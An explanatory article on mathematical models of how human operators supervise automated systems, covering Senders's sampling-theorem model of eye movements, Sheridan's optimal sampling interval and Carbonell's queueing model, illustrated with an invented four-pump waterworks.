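# Mathematical models of how people supervise automated systems

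## What a supervisor of automation does, and what a model of it must predict

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it run and steps in when needed. This person is called the operator, and what the automation controls, such as an aircraft, a power station, a chemical plant or a row of pumps, is called the process. Since the 1950s, engineers and psychologists have built mathematical models of parts of the operator's work, such as how often the operator looks at each dial or how quickly they notice a failure. The models are meant to help designers of control rooms and cockpits work out how much one person can oversee before they build one.

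In manual control, the older arrangement, a person makes every correction. A driver who sees the car drift towards the edge of the lane turns the wheel, sees the effect and corrects again. Engineers call this cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting a closed loop, and the driver is always part of it. In supervisory control, a computer runs the loop, while the operator gives it targets, receives information from it and adjusts it from time to time. Niemeyer (2016), in *Telerobotics*, puts the two at opposite ends of a spectrum. It runs from a user moving a robot directly, with no automated help, to a user giving only high-level commands to a robot that needs considerable intelligence of its own.

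The word "supervisory" comes from an analogy with management. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the staff, the less the manager has to take part in the work. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a 1983 workshop of nine specialists, apply this analogy to a person and a set of automated subsystems. Under their strict definition, the computer closes a loop itself, sensing what has happened and correcting its own action without waiting for the operator. Their broad definition also covers a computer that only condenses data for a display, or expands a short command into a series of detailed movements without checking their effect. In either case the operator works through the computer, and may not know whether it is closing a loop.

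A simple example of supervising automation is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. In larger systems, one operator may direct many low-level controllers through a single computer. The operator acts intermittently, does more thinking than manual control, and cannot follow everything happening at once.

### Where the idea came from

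The idea of supervisory control grew out of the problem of operating mechanical arms from far away. Engineers already had arms that a person could work through direct linkages over short distances. Space flight raised the prospect of controlling one on the Moon from Earth, where the operator would see the result of each movement only after a delay. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed giving the remote unit its own computer, which would make limited decisions on the spot under the operator's supervision.

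In the same year, McCandlish (1967) tested the idea on a simulated arm in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. The operator watched a screen showing a pair of fingers, a block and two holes in the ground, and steered the fingers with two knobs to put the block into the target hole. In some runs the operator could also call up three automatic routines. One grasped and lifted the block, one lowered it and searched for the hole, and one set it down and released it. Using the routines took more training than direct control, and it eased the perceptual burden more than it shortened the job. Even when a routine was moving the fingers, operators tended to want a picture so they could check that it was doing what they had intended. McCandlish reported this only as anecdote, and the task was very simple. In other runs McCandlish showed the picture only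 intermittently, and performance did not seem to suffer, an early hint that an operator need not watch all the time.

By 1976 the subject was large enough for a NATO-sponsored symposium at Berchtesgaden in West Germany. Sheridan and Johannsen edited its papers as *Monitoring Behavior and Supervisory Control*, and defined monitoring as the systematic observation of several sources of information to determine whether operations are normal and to diagnose the trouble if they are not. *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1976), a chapter of that volume, describes an operator who divides attention among displays and occasionally sends new programs to a computer that continuously controls a physical process. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) divides the years from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers worked first on displays and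 controls, then on the dynamics of the whole loop with a human inside it, and finally on computers that aid or carry out the operator's decisions. The mathematics of supervision owes much to the middle phase, when engineers learned to model the person and the machine in the same equations.

### Four pumps, five functions, four modes

For example, one operator in a waterworks control room oversees four automatic pumps. A controller on each pump measures the outlet pressure and adjusts the motor's speed to hold the pressure at 5.0 bar. Each pump has a pressure gauge and an alarm that sounds when the pressure leaves the range from 4.4 to 5.6 bar. The gauges are so far apart that the operator can read only one at a time. The pumps differ in how fast their pressure fluctuates and how much a fault costs, as these invented figures show.

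| Pump | Time taken by the fastest appreciable swing in pressure, up and down | Loss for each minute outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | $10 |
| B | 50 seconds | $20 |
| C | 100 seconds | $50 |
| D | 200 seconds | $100 |

Sheridan and Hennessy break the operator's work into five functions, which follow one another in a cycle:

- **Plan.** The operator decides which pumps to run tonight and at what pressure.
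- **Instruct.** The operator enters those pressures and the starting times into the computer.
- **Monitor.** The operator watches the automatic running and makes small adjustments to the target pressures.
- **Intervene.** When pump B misbehaves, the operator breaks into its automatic control, shuts it down or regulates it by hand.
- **Learn.** The operator notices that B gives trouble after cold nights, and plans differently next time.

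The loops in this cycle take different amounts of time. Monitoring and adjusting feed back on each other almost at once. An intervention takes longer to lead to new instructions, and what the operator learns may take much longer to change the plans. Other versions of the list divide the work differently. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) treats discovering that the automation has failed or finished its task as a separate function. Detection has its own mathematics, which is a good reason to model it separately from routine monitoring.

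The operator's tasks also depend on the mode the process is in. Sheridan and Hennessy name four modes: normal starting and stopping, normal running, the management of faults during operation, and non-operation, when the process is idle because of maintenance, repair or lack of demand. Planning matters mainly in starting and stopping, while monitoring matters in all four modes. The division of labour between person and computer also changes with the mode. In the nuclear power stations of the early 1980s, electronic circuits triggered the main safety systems in an extreme emergency and the operators took the follow-up actions, but in less threatening failures the operators managed everything themselves. A model that fits normal running may therefore be of little use for the first minutes of a fault.

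### The few ideas the mathematics needs

The pressure at each pump varies as customers open and close their taps. It is a random signal, so an engineer cannot predict its next value exactly but can describe its average, how far it typically departs from that average, and how fast it changes. The usual measure of the departures is the variance, which is the average of their squares. Suppose five readings are 4.7, 5.1, 5.3, 4.9 and 5.0 bar. Their average is 5.0, the squared departures are 0.09, 0.01, 0.09, 0.01 and 0, and the variance is 0.20 / 5 = 0.04. Its square root, 0.2 bar, is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the gauge. If the pressure follows a bell curve with that average and standard deviation, a healthy pump will lie outside the range from 4.4 to 5.6 bar about once in 370 readings, so even a perfectly accurate alarm set at those limits will sometimes sound when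 the pump has not failed.

The state of a process is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines how the process will behave. A pump's state includes more than its pressure, since a gauge at 5.0 bar may belong to a pump that is holding steady or to one whose pressure is falling. The state also includes the rate at which the pressure is changing and the wear on a bearing, which no instrument measures. Sheridan's 1984 report therefore distinguishes measured variables from true state variables. The operator uses an internal model, a representation of how the process works, to estimate the true state from the measurements and predict what the process will do.

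The expected cost of a choice is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the operator suspects that a seal on pump D is about to fail. If it fails unnoticed, the pressure will be out of range for 50 minutes, at a loss of $5,000. Inspecting the seal costs $60 in other work and prevents the loss. If the chance of failure is 2 per cent, not inspecting has an expected cost of 0.02 × $5,000 = $100. This is more than the $60 cost of inspecting, so the inspection is worthwhile.

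That calculation has the parts of a quantitative model. The input is the probability of failure, *p*. The parameters, fixed for the occasion, are the loss *L* and the cost of inspection *c*. The rule is to inspect when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, so the model predicts that the operator will inspect whenever *p* exceeds *c*/*L*, which is 60/5,000, or 1.2 per cent. An experimenter can test this prediction by showing operators a range of probabilities and recording when they inspect, which would not be possible with a flow chart that only had boxes marked "assess" and "decide".

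In *Preview of Models of the Human Monitor/Supervisor*, Sheridan (1976) recalls nontechnical friends asking how anyone had the audacity to reduce human behaviour to equations. He answered that the equations predict the aspects of behaviour that matter when the stimulus and response are well defined and the criterion for deciding is straightforward. Reading a gauge meets those conditions fairly well, but working out why three pumps have stopped together does not.

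### What an ideal operator would do, and what operators do

The rule for inspecting pump D is a normative model, which describes what an ideal operator would do under stated goals and limits. A descriptive model is a formula fitted to records of what operators actually do. If most operators in the records inspect only when the chance of failure reaches about 3 per cent, a descriptive model puts the threshold at 3 per cent, even if an ideal operator would use a different one.

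Normative models in this field take much of their form from control theory. The engineer writes equations for the process, the means available to control it, and an objective function, which is a formula that rates performance by error, time, energy and other criteria. The engineer then uses these equations to calculate the best possible way to control the process. Sheridan and Hennessy doubt that people can ever meet this standard, because nobody fully understands a real process, and people usually have different objective functions, which none of them can state precisely. They add that people can act only within narrow limits of speed, power and precision.

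Many modellers respond by writing some of the limits into the problem. They give the operator a reaction delay, a certain error in reading a gauge, or eyes that can rest on only one gauge at a time, and then work out the best that such an operator could do. With the four pumps, the ideal operator makes the best use of a limited number of glances instead of knowing every pressure at every instant. The assumption that people are optimal within human limits is more plausible for trained people with long practice, because they have had time to discover what works. Sheridan and Hennessy insist on experienced subjects in experiments for supervisory research. There is also often only one best way to do a job, so the assumption yields a definite prediction from a few parameters. Where people fall short of that prediction, the size of the shortfall may point to a poor display or a gap in training.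 Sheridan's later textbook, *Humans and Automation*, has an appendix on the elements of the most important normative models.

The assumption can also make a model hard to refute. An operator who waits for a 3 per cent chance of failure before inspecting pump D looks careless if the loss is $5,000. The same behaviour is optimal for someone who values the loss at $2,000, since 60/2,000 is 3 per cent. A modeller who can adjust the operator's goals and limits after seeing the data can make almost any behaviour look optimal. A good fit is therefore evidence for the model only if the modeller measures those goals and limits separately, or if values fitted in one experiment predict the results of the next.

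### The questions the operator faces

During an ordinary shift the operator of the four pumps has to answer questions of quite different kinds, and each has its own group of models:

1. How often does each gauge need a look, when the pressure at A can swing within seconds and the pressure at D takes minutes?
2. Which gauge should come next, when a minute out of range costs ten times as much at D as at A?
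3. If two pumps need attention together, which one can wait, and how many pumps could one person handle before the jobs piled up?
4. What is the pressure doing now, given a reading that is slightly wrong and already some seconds old?
5. Is 5.5 bar an ordinary fluctuation or the beginning of a failure?
6. When an alarm sounds, should the operator act on it at once or check the gauge first, and should the pump stay on automatic?
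7. A higher pressure serves the upper floors better, but it uses more energy and wears out the seals. Which setting is good enough on all three counts?

The answers depend on one another, because an operator who is diagnosing pump B is not watching the gauge on D. Some researchers have therefore tried to combine the models into a simulation of a whole operator, although the 1983 workshop concluded that no single model of supervisory control was yet appropriate.

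## How often to look: sampling according to how fast a signal changes

A reading goes out of date sooner on a fast-moving gauge than on a slow one, so the operator of the four pumps has to check pump A's gauge more often than pump D's. Communications engineers had already worked out how often electrical signals need to be sampled.

Suppose that the pressure at pump A follows a sine wave between 4.6 and 5.4 bar, with a 20-second cycle. An operator who reads the gauge every 20 seconds always sees the same point of the wave and would think the pressure was constant. Readings every 15 seconds might be 5.0, 4.6, 5.0, 5.4 and 5.0 bar, which look like a wave with a 60-second cycle. Even readings every 10 seconds can mislead, because both readings in a cycle may fall when the pressure is passing through 5.0 bar. If the operator reads the gauge more often than every 10 seconds, only the true wave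 fits the readings, as long as the pressure has no faster fluctuations.

A real pressure signal is irregular, but mathematically it is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies. Its bandwidth, *W*, is the highest frequency at which it varies appreciably, in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Pump A's fastest swing takes 20 seconds, so its bandwidth is 1/20, or 0.05 Hz. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, 2*W* evenly spaced readings per second are enough to reconstruct the whole signal, including its values between readings. For pump A, that means one reading every 10 seconds.

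In the 1950s John Senders, a pioneer of research on how people work with machines, applied the sampling theorem to eye movements. He reasoned that a person who looks at one dial after another is taking samples, so an ideal observer must look at a dial of bandwidth *W* at least 2*W* times a second. The minimum falls to *W* times a second if the observer can also see how fast the pointer is moving. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) explain this with a sine wave in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. One reading per cycle is enough if it gives the wave's slope as well as its height.

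### How much time the gauges take

The eyes can rest on only one dial at a time, so a dial takes up a share of the operator's time equal to its glance rate multiplied by the length of each glance. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, add these shares to get the total visual load:

total load = 2*W*₁*D*₁ + 2*W*₂*D*₂ + …

Here *D* is the length of a glance in seconds. If the total comes to more than 1, the operator cannot keep up.

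In the experiments that Senders knew of, a glance at an aircraft instrument lasted about 0.4 seconds on average, including the time to move the eyes there. The four pumps have bandwidths of 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 Hz, so they need only 0.17 glances a second, or about 7 per cent of the operator's time. If the waterworks replaced them with four pumps whose pressure fluctuated faster, the load would look like this:

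| Bandwidth (Hz) | Glances needed per second | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 32% |
| **Total: 0.75** | **1.5** | **60%** |

Doubling every bandwidth would require 3 glances a second and raise the load to 120 per cent, which is impossible. At 0.4 seconds each, the eyes can make at most 2.5 glances a second, so one person can monitor a total bandwidth of no more than 1.25 Hz. An operator who could also read the speed of the pointers would need only half as many glances and could manage the doubled task at 60 per cent load, provided that reading the speed did not lengthen each glance. A designer can use the same calculation to decide whether to add a fifth gauge to the original four. Those four take up 60 per cent of the operator's time, so the remaining 40 per cent leaves room for a gauge with a bandwidth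 of up to 0.4 / (2 × 0.4) = 0.5 Hz.

The length of a glance also depends on how accurately the operator has to read the dial. Senders calculated it as *D* = *K* log₂(*A*/*E*) + *C*, where *A* is the typical size of the signal's swings, *E* is the permitted error, and *C* covers the eye movement and the shortest possible glance. *K* is the time needed to take in one bit of information, which is enough to halve the range of possible readings. With *K* at 0.2 seconds and *C* at 0.1, values that Senders and colleagues thought reasonable, reading a pressure with a standard deviation of 0.2 bar takes 0.3 seconds to within 0.1 bar and 0.5 seconds to within 0.05 bar. For the four faster pumps, the greater accuracy would raise the load from 45 to 75 per cent.

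### Four dials, then six

Senders first tested the theory on five students who watched four dials with irregularly moving pointers. The bandwidths were 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz. The students pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold, and they did this for an hour a day for 30 days while a camera took a three-minute sample of their eye movements from each hour. The average glance rates fell close to a straight line:

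glance rate = 0.05 + 2.44*W*

The correlation, *r*, was 0.98, where 1 would mean that every point lay exactly on the line. The slope was a little steeper than the 2 that the theorem requires.

In 1964 Senders and colleagues began a further series with five high-school students and six dials. The slowest dial had a bandwidth of 0.03 Hz and the fastest 0.48 Hz, with the others at 0.05, 0.12, 0.20 and 0.32 Hz. The students had at least ten hours of training. Again the glance rates lay almost exactly on a line (*r* = 0.99), but across four experiments the line was much shallower:

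glance rate = 0.18 + 0.61*W*

On this line, the students looked at the slowest dial about three times as often as the theorem requires and at the fastest only half as often. The bandwidths add up to 1.20 Hz in both series, so a heavier total load cannot be the reason.

Senders suspected that memory was part of the explanation. The theorem allows nearly 17 seconds between glances at a 0.03 Hz dial, and by then a student may have forgotten the last reading. Looking again to refresh it would take time away from the fast dials. In the four-dial experiment, the longest gap allowed was only about 6 seconds. Another suggestion was that the students could read the pointers' speed, which would reduce the required slope to 1. Eisma and colleagues object that reading speed cannot explain why four dials and six gave different results.

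The signals themselves may also have contributed. They were sums of sine waves, which Senders and colleagues thought were more predictable than truly random movement. The swings may also have been slightly smaller on the fast dials than on the slow ones, making the fast dials less likely to cross the threshold and so less worth watching.

Some of the shortfall came from how the researchers counted looks. Two looks in a row at the same dial appear on film as one long glance, most often with the fastest dial. That dial had 40 per cent of the total bandwidth, so if the students picked each dial in proportion to its bandwidth, the camera would miss 40 per cent of the looks at it. Correcting for the missed looks raised the slope in the first six-dial experiment from about 0.6 to 1.34. The four-dial line adds up to 3.1 glances a second, more than the supposed limit of 2.5. Either those glances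 were shorter than 0.4 seconds, or the count already included an allowance for repeated looks. The two published slopes may therefore exaggerate the difference in behaviour.

Because of an equipment fault, one student monitored a panel whose fastest dial had stopped working. She looked at that dial 20 times in the first minute, 12 times in the second and not at all in the tenth, and she shifted those glances almost evenly to the other five dials. A motionless pointer is unlikely to have attracted her attention, so she seems to have been acting on an expectation that took several minutes to fade. This is only one person's record, but it is direct evidence that people learn where to look.

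The straight lines are weaker evidence for the sampling theorem than they appear. The students only had to notice when a pointer crossed a threshold, not reconstruct the signals. Senders and colleagues recognised that this task would produce glance rates proportional to bandwidth anyway, because the swings and thresholds were the same on every dial. The pointer on a dial with twice the bandwidth goes through the same kind of movements in half the time, so almost any sensible rule would lead a person to look at it twice as often. The theorem's more distinctive prediction is the slope of 2, but the slopes from the two series differ by a factor of four before any correction.

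### Three rules for choosing the next glance

Senders did not think people look at dials on a fixed timetable. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* (Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, 2020) describes three models he used: periodic sampling, random constrained sampling and conditional sampling.

In the periodic model, the observer looks at each dial at fixed intervals of 1/(2*W*) seconds. For the four faster pumps, the intervals are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 seconds, and the observer can keep to this schedule because each interval is exactly twice the next. With most other combinations of bandwidths, two dials will sooner or later be due for a look at the same moment, and the observer will have to look at one of them late.

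In the random constrained model, the observer follows no timetable and picks each dial at random, with a probability equal to its share of the total bandwidth. The slowest of the four faster pumps has a share of 0.05/0.75, or 1 in 15. If the operator makes a new glance every 0.4 seconds, the average gap between looks at this pump is 6 seconds, but about 18 per cent of the gaps exceed the theorem's 10-second limit. The model also predicts how often the eyes will move between any two dials, with a probability of twice the product of their shares. Of every 100 pairs of successive looks, about 28 would be between the two fastest pumps and fewer than two between the two slowest. A designer could use those figures to decide which gauges to put side by side.

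In the conditional model, when the observer looks again depends on the last reading. A pointer close to its limit needs another look sooner than one in the middle of the scale. Jerome Elkind's version, worked out for the 1966 report, starts from ρ(*τ*), the correlation between readings taken *τ* seconds apart, which is 1 when no time has passed and falls as the gap grows. If the last reading was *y* above the average, the best forecast for *τ* seconds later is ρ(*τ*)*y* above the average. The variance around that forecast is σ²(1 − ρ(*τ*)²), where σ is the signal's standard deviation. As time passes, the forecast moves back towards the average and the uncertainty around it grows. The observer looks again when the chance of being over the limit reaches some tolerable level.

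Pump A has an average pressure of 5.0 bar, a standard deviation of 0.2 and an upper limit of 5.6. If all frequencies up to 0.05 Hz contribute equally to the pressure's variation, an operator who accepts a 1 per cent risk that the pressure is above the limit should look again 3.6 seconds after reading 5.4 bar, but only 1.4 seconds after reading 5.5. After a reading of 5.0, the risk never reaches 1 per cent. In a related version of the model, the observer would then wait no longer than the ordinary sampling interval, 10 seconds for this pump.

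Senders could not test the conditional model properly. His cameras recorded where the students were looking, but he had no synchronised record of where the pointers were.

### What eye trackers added

Eisma and colleagues supplied that record in 2018. Their 86 participants watched seven 90-second videos of six dials with Senders's bandwidths and pressed the space bar whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. An eye tracker took 2,000 measurements a second, compared with 12 frames a second for Senders's film. Glance rates rose with bandwidth with a slope of 0.64, close to the 0.61 found in the earlier six-dial experiments.

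These participants had practised for only 20 seconds, on a single dial. Their slope was already 0.61 in the first video and rose only to 0.68 in the last, so they can hardly have relied on detailed knowledge of how each dial behaved. Conditional sampling, which is incompatible with a fixed timetable, could explain this. The synchronised recordings showed that participants were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was near the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. They also looked more at fast-moving pointers. When the pointer of a slow dial happened to move at about 40 degrees a second, participants looked at it about as much as at a fast dial.

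The arrangement of the dials also affected the slope. It was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel and 0.44 when they were in opposite corners, although it did not fall steadily across the five arrangements in between. Bandwidth alone cannot explain this difference. The researchers related their findings to the SEEV model, which adds salience (how much something stands out), effort and value to the expectation of change.

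People can respond to a pointer's movement before looking at it only if they can see the movement from the corner of the eye. Senders tried to prevent this by spacing the dials about 12 degrees apart and using thin pointers. But in 1955 he and two colleagues had found that people could almost perfectly distinguish dial settings that differed by 45 degrees, even when the dial was as much as 40 degrees from their line of sight.

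In *Expectancy or Salience?*, Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023) tested the role of peripheral vision. Their 33 participants watched shortened versions of the same seven videos twice, once with the whole panel visible and once through a circular window that followed their gaze. The window was slightly larger than one dial and hid all the others.

| Measure | Whole panel visible | One dial visible |
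|---|---|---|
| Slope of glance rate against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Threshold crossings detected | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| False presses per second | 0.117 | 0.059 |

Without peripheral vision, participants spread their glances almost evenly over the dials and looked at each one for longer. Fast pointers no longer attracted extra attention. Participants still spent more time on dials whose pointers were near the threshold, perhaps because they stayed on such a dial once they had found it.

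In this task, most of the relation between bandwidth and glance rate depended on movement that people could see from the corner of the eye. High-bandwidth pointers move faster on average, so a person whose eyes go to whatever is moving will appear to know the bandwidths. The study is less informative about trained operators, because the dials changed places in every video and participants had only a minute to learn each arrangement, whereas Senders's first students had 30 hours. Even with the window, participants gave the faster dials more of their attention at the end of the minute than at the start. Eisma and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with hours of practice on one arrangement.

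The result matters for control rooms with gauges on different walls or separate screen pages. An operator there is in much the same position as a participant looking through the window, and has to rely on memory, experience and alarms to decide where to look. Someone whose gauges are close together can see a sudden movement before the next look is due under the model.

### The model's assumptions, and its use in a cockpit

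*Approaches to Human Performance Modeling*, a chapter of a 1990 report by the US National Research Council, sets out the conditions under which Senders's predictions hold. The observers must be highly practiced. The signals must be stationary, meaning their average, variance and bandwidth stay the same over time. All the dials must be equally important and have no meaning for the observers beyond the task. The observers must only watch and report, without having to reset anything.

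The waterworks violates most of these conditions. Demand for water rises in the morning, so it is not stationary, and a glance rate that suited pump A at four o'clock may be too low at seven. An operator who changes a target pressure also changes the signal they are monitoring, and cannot read the other gauges while doing so. When pump B fails, its gauge matters more than the rest, whatever its bandwidth. According to the chapter, predictions also get worse when several operators share the monitoring, or when there are so many displays that eye movements and short-term memory become the limiting factors.

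In 1950 Paul Fitts and two colleagues reported on the eye movements of 40 pilots during landing approaches and concluded that the pilots looked most often at the most important instruments. Neville Moray later suggested that the pilots may have looked at those instruments most often because their pointers moved fastest. Eisma and colleagues point out that the pilots' data could not settle the question, because Fitts's team had not recorded the instrument readings. Senders's experiments could not settle it either, because all the dials in them were equally important.

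Clement, Jex and Graham applied the model to a real aircraft cockpit in 1968 to predict the pilot's workload and the best layout of the instruments. According to *Approaches to Human Performance Modeling*, they had to make several arbitrary corrections. They assumed from observation that pilots sampled considerably faster than the theorem requires, and they gave no theoretical reason for the values they chose. Their predicted layout nevertheless matched the one that had evolved in that aircraft.

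The match is better evidence for the model's relative predictions than for its absolute ones. A good layout depends mainly on which instruments pilots look at most and which ones they look at in succession, and neither changes if every glance rate rises by the same factor. Estimated workload, however, rises by that factor too. If the operator of the four faster pumps looked at every gauge one and a half times as often as the theorem requires, the load would be 90 per cent instead of 60, and adding the fifth gauge that seemed to fit would overload them.

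## Where to look: weighing the cost of not knowing

Bandwidth measures how quickly a reading goes out of date, but not how much harm an outdated reading can do. The pressure at pump A changes ten times as fast as the pressure at pump D, so under the sampling theorem A's gauge needs ten times as many looks. But the theorem doesn't include the cost of a minute out of range, which is $100 at D and only $10 at A.

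### The price of a look

Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, worked out how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the greatest net benefit. He assumed that the supervisor resets the controls at each look, using the best information available. Waiting too long leaves the controls set for conditions that have since changed, while looking too often wastes time and effort.

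In the simplest case, the operator reads a gauge, sets a control to match it and leaves the control there until the next look. The error is zero at first, and its variance then grows steadily, as *kt*, where *t* is the time since the look. Each look costs *S*, and squared error costs *C* per second. If the operator looks every *T* seconds, the expected cost of error climbs from zero to *CkT* and averages *CkT*/2. The price of the look, spread over the interval, is *S*/*T* per second. Together they come to

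cost per second = *S*/*T* + *CkT*/2

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where a small change in *T* alters both terms by the same amount, which happens when *S*/*T*² = *Ck*/2. The best interval is therefore

*T** = √(2*S*/(*Ck*))

With *S* = 1, *C* = 1 and *k* = 0.02, the operator should look every 10 seconds. The cost is then 0.2 per second, half from looking and half from error.

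Because of the square root, the best interval depends only weakly on its inputs. Making errors four times as costly only halves the interval. The total cost is also quite flat around its minimum. An operator may never notice that looking every 5 seconds, or every 20, raises the cost to 0.25 per second, a quarter more than necessary.

The formula gives a very different schedule for the four pumps from the one based on bandwidth. Suppose the cost of error at each pump is proportional to its loss per minute, and all four pressures have the same standard deviation, so that *k* is proportional to bandwidth. Pressure changes ten times as fast at A as at D, but errors at A cost a tenth as much. These differences cancel, so the best interval is the same for both pumps. It is also the same for C, and about 12 per cent longer for B.

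If the process stays within bounds, the operator's uncertainty cannot keep growing steadily. At a healthy pump, the variance of the operator's error levels off at the variance of the pressure itself. If the penalty for looking is high enough, the operator then does best to leave the control at its average setting and never look. In the numerical example, if the variance approaches its ceiling exponentially, never looking is best when the ceiling is below about 0.14, a level that steady growth would reach in 7 seconds.

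Sheridan's procedure is more general than this case. It uses preposterior analysis, a method from Bayesian decision theory for valuing information before collecting it. The analyst considers every reading that a look might give, finds the best control setting for each, and averages the payoffs, weighting each by the probability of its reading. The value of the look is this average minus the payoff from the best setting chosen without looking.

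For example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that demand for water is high, and choosing the wrong target pressure costs $40. Without looking, the operator's best choice is to assume demand is low, for an expected loss of 0.3 × $40 = $12. A look would reveal the demand and avoid the loss, so it is worth up to $12. A second look immediately afterwards is worth almost nothing because the operator already knows the demand, but looking again becomes more valuable as demand has time to change. The simple formula describes the same increase. After *t* seconds, the operator's uncertainty costs *Ckt* per second, which a fresh reading would remove.

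### How people choose the interval

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, gave people a task of almost exactly this form. Participants set a control to match a randomly varying input and decided when to sample the input again. Their score was the mean squared difference between the input and the control plus the sampling cost per unit of time. They departed from the optimal strategy in several consistent ways, including a reluctance to choose long intervals between samples even when those were optimal. The input was filtered random noise, whose variance levels off, so very long intervals can be optimal when the sampling cost is high.

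Sheridan and Rouse also calculated what kind of input would have made each participant's choices closest to optimal. In the numerical example, someone who looks every 5 seconds instead of every 10 behaves as though *k* were 0.08 instead of 0.02. The difference measures the departure from the optimum and suggests that this person's internal model overestimates how fast the signal drifts.

As with the inspection of pump D, private costs that differ from those in the scoring could explain the same choice. For instance, this participant may give errors four times their scored weight. The flat minimum could also explain it, since a participant who loses only a quarter more than necessary has little reason to change. If operators in control rooms share this reluctance, they will check slow, steady processes when they could be checking others.

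### Instruments that compete for attention

A glance at a gauge takes less than half a second. Its main drawback is the risk that something goes wrong meanwhile on a gauge the operator is not reading. *A Queueing Model of Many-Instrument Visual Sampling* (Carbonell, 1966) uses this idea to model how the pilot of a high-performance jet reads instruments. The instruments wait in a queue for the pilot, who reads one at a time. The urgency of each instrument depends on the risk of leaving it unread, and each one rejoins the queue as soon as the pilot has read it.

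In another model of the same year, by Richard Smallwood, the observer always looks next at the instrument most likely to be over its limit. Baron and Kleinman (1968), in *The Human as an Optimal Controller and Information Processor*, report that the model gave encouraging results when Smallwood tested it against Senders's data, in which every crossing was equally important. Carbonell's model also weights each probability by the cost of a crossing, which Smallwood's leaves out.

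The probability comes from a forecast, as in the conditional model that Elkind worked out for Senders. Elkind's forecast drifts back to the signal's average without help, but Carbonell thought a fast aircraft would not correct itself. In his model, if the pilot does nothing, the forecast stays at the last reading while the uncertainty around it grows. If the pilot makes a correction, the forecast moves back towards the desired value. The variance around the forecast after *t* seconds is

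σ²(1 − ρ(*t*)² + *Ht*)

Here σ and ρ(*t*) are the standard deviation and correlation from Elkind's formula. The small constant *H* allows for the pilot's forgetting and slow drift in the aircraft. Because *Ht* keeps growing, the probability of a crossing approaches 1 on any instrument the pilot ignores for long enough.

Carbonell described the risk as cost multiplied by probability, but the formula in the full report of the model's test, Senders, Carbonell and Ward (1969), in *Human Visual Sampling Processes*, uses the odds instead:

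risk = cost × *P*/(1 − *P*)

An instrument's risk is its cost multiplied by the odds that it is beyond its limit, *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability that it is. The pilot looks at the instrument with the largest risk, which leaves the smallest total risk on the others. The odds are almost the same as the probability when *P* is small, but they rise steeply as *P* approaches 1, so even an instrument of little importance eventually gets a look. For example, if pump A has a cost of $10 and a 90 per cent chance of being out of range, its risk is $10 × 9 = $90. If pump D has a cost of $100 and a 20 per cent chance, its risk is $100 × 0.25 = $25, so the operator looks at A. Multiplying cost by probability instead would give $9 for A and $20 for D, and the operator would look at D.

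In one example of choosing among the four gauges, the forecast for each pump is its last reading, and the uncertainty around each forecast has grown to a standard deviation of 0.2 bar.

| Pump | Last reading (bar) | Chance of being outside 4.4–5.6 bar | Loss per minute | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.3 | 6.7% | $10 | $0.72 |
| B | 5.0 | 0.3% | $20 | $0.05 |
| C | 5.2 | 2.3% | $50 | $1.17 |
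| D | 5.1 | 0.6% | $100 | $0.65 |

The operator looks at C's gauge. Smallwood's rule would select A, which is the most likely to be out of range, and a rule based on cost alone would select D. If the gauge shows 5.0 bar, C's risk drops almost to zero and the operator looks at A next.

The queue was too complicated to solve with equations, so Carbonell simulated it on a computer. When he made *H* large, the simulated pilot read the instruments at nearly regular intervals, much as in Senders's periodic model. When past readings had more influence than *H*, the intervals became irregular, as they do in real flights under stress.

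### Three pilots in a flight simulator

*A Queueing Model of Visual Sampling Experimental Validation* (Carbonell, Ward and Senders, 1968) compared the model with the eye movements of pilots in a Link trainer, a flight simulator. Electrodes recorded the eye movements of three pilots as they flew a level stretch with the start of a descent, a full turn and a landing approach. The researchers analysed seven of these runs. For each run, the computer used the recorded instrument signals to generate a sequence of 240 looks of 0.4 seconds each, covering 96 seconds of flight.

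The model's simulated shares of looks were close to the pilots' actual shares. During a turn, one pilot gave 41.9 per cent of his looks to pitch and roll, 25.4 per cent to the altimeter and 25.0 per cent to the heading. The model predicted 43.8, 20.4 and 27.9 per cent. The average error per instrument ranged from about 1 to 3.6 percentage points across the seven runs. According to Senders and colleagues, the model accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variance overall, and its predictions correlated better with the pilots' looks than the sampling theorem's did.

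The model needed five constants for each instrument, so these were not pure predictions. Two came from the recorded signals. The researchers derived the other three (the threshold, the cost and the divergence constant *H*) mainly from questionnaires that the pilots filled in after flying. A simulation with six instruments therefore used 30 constants to predict how the pilots divided their looks among five groups, since pitch and roll counted as one.

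The researchers also chose some of the constants after seeing where the pilots had looked. One pilot had rubbed out his first estimates of cost for the landing and written new ones. The new figures gave distorted results, so they used the old ones, which were still legible. Another pilot had first marked the rate-of-climb indicator as not applicable and later gave it a cost. He hardly ever looked at it, so the researchers set the cost to zero. They tried several multipliers for *H* and changed how they calculated bandwidth when early runs showed a pattern of errors. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that the model needed tuning to each pilot and flight phase, and thought it was too early to use it for design.

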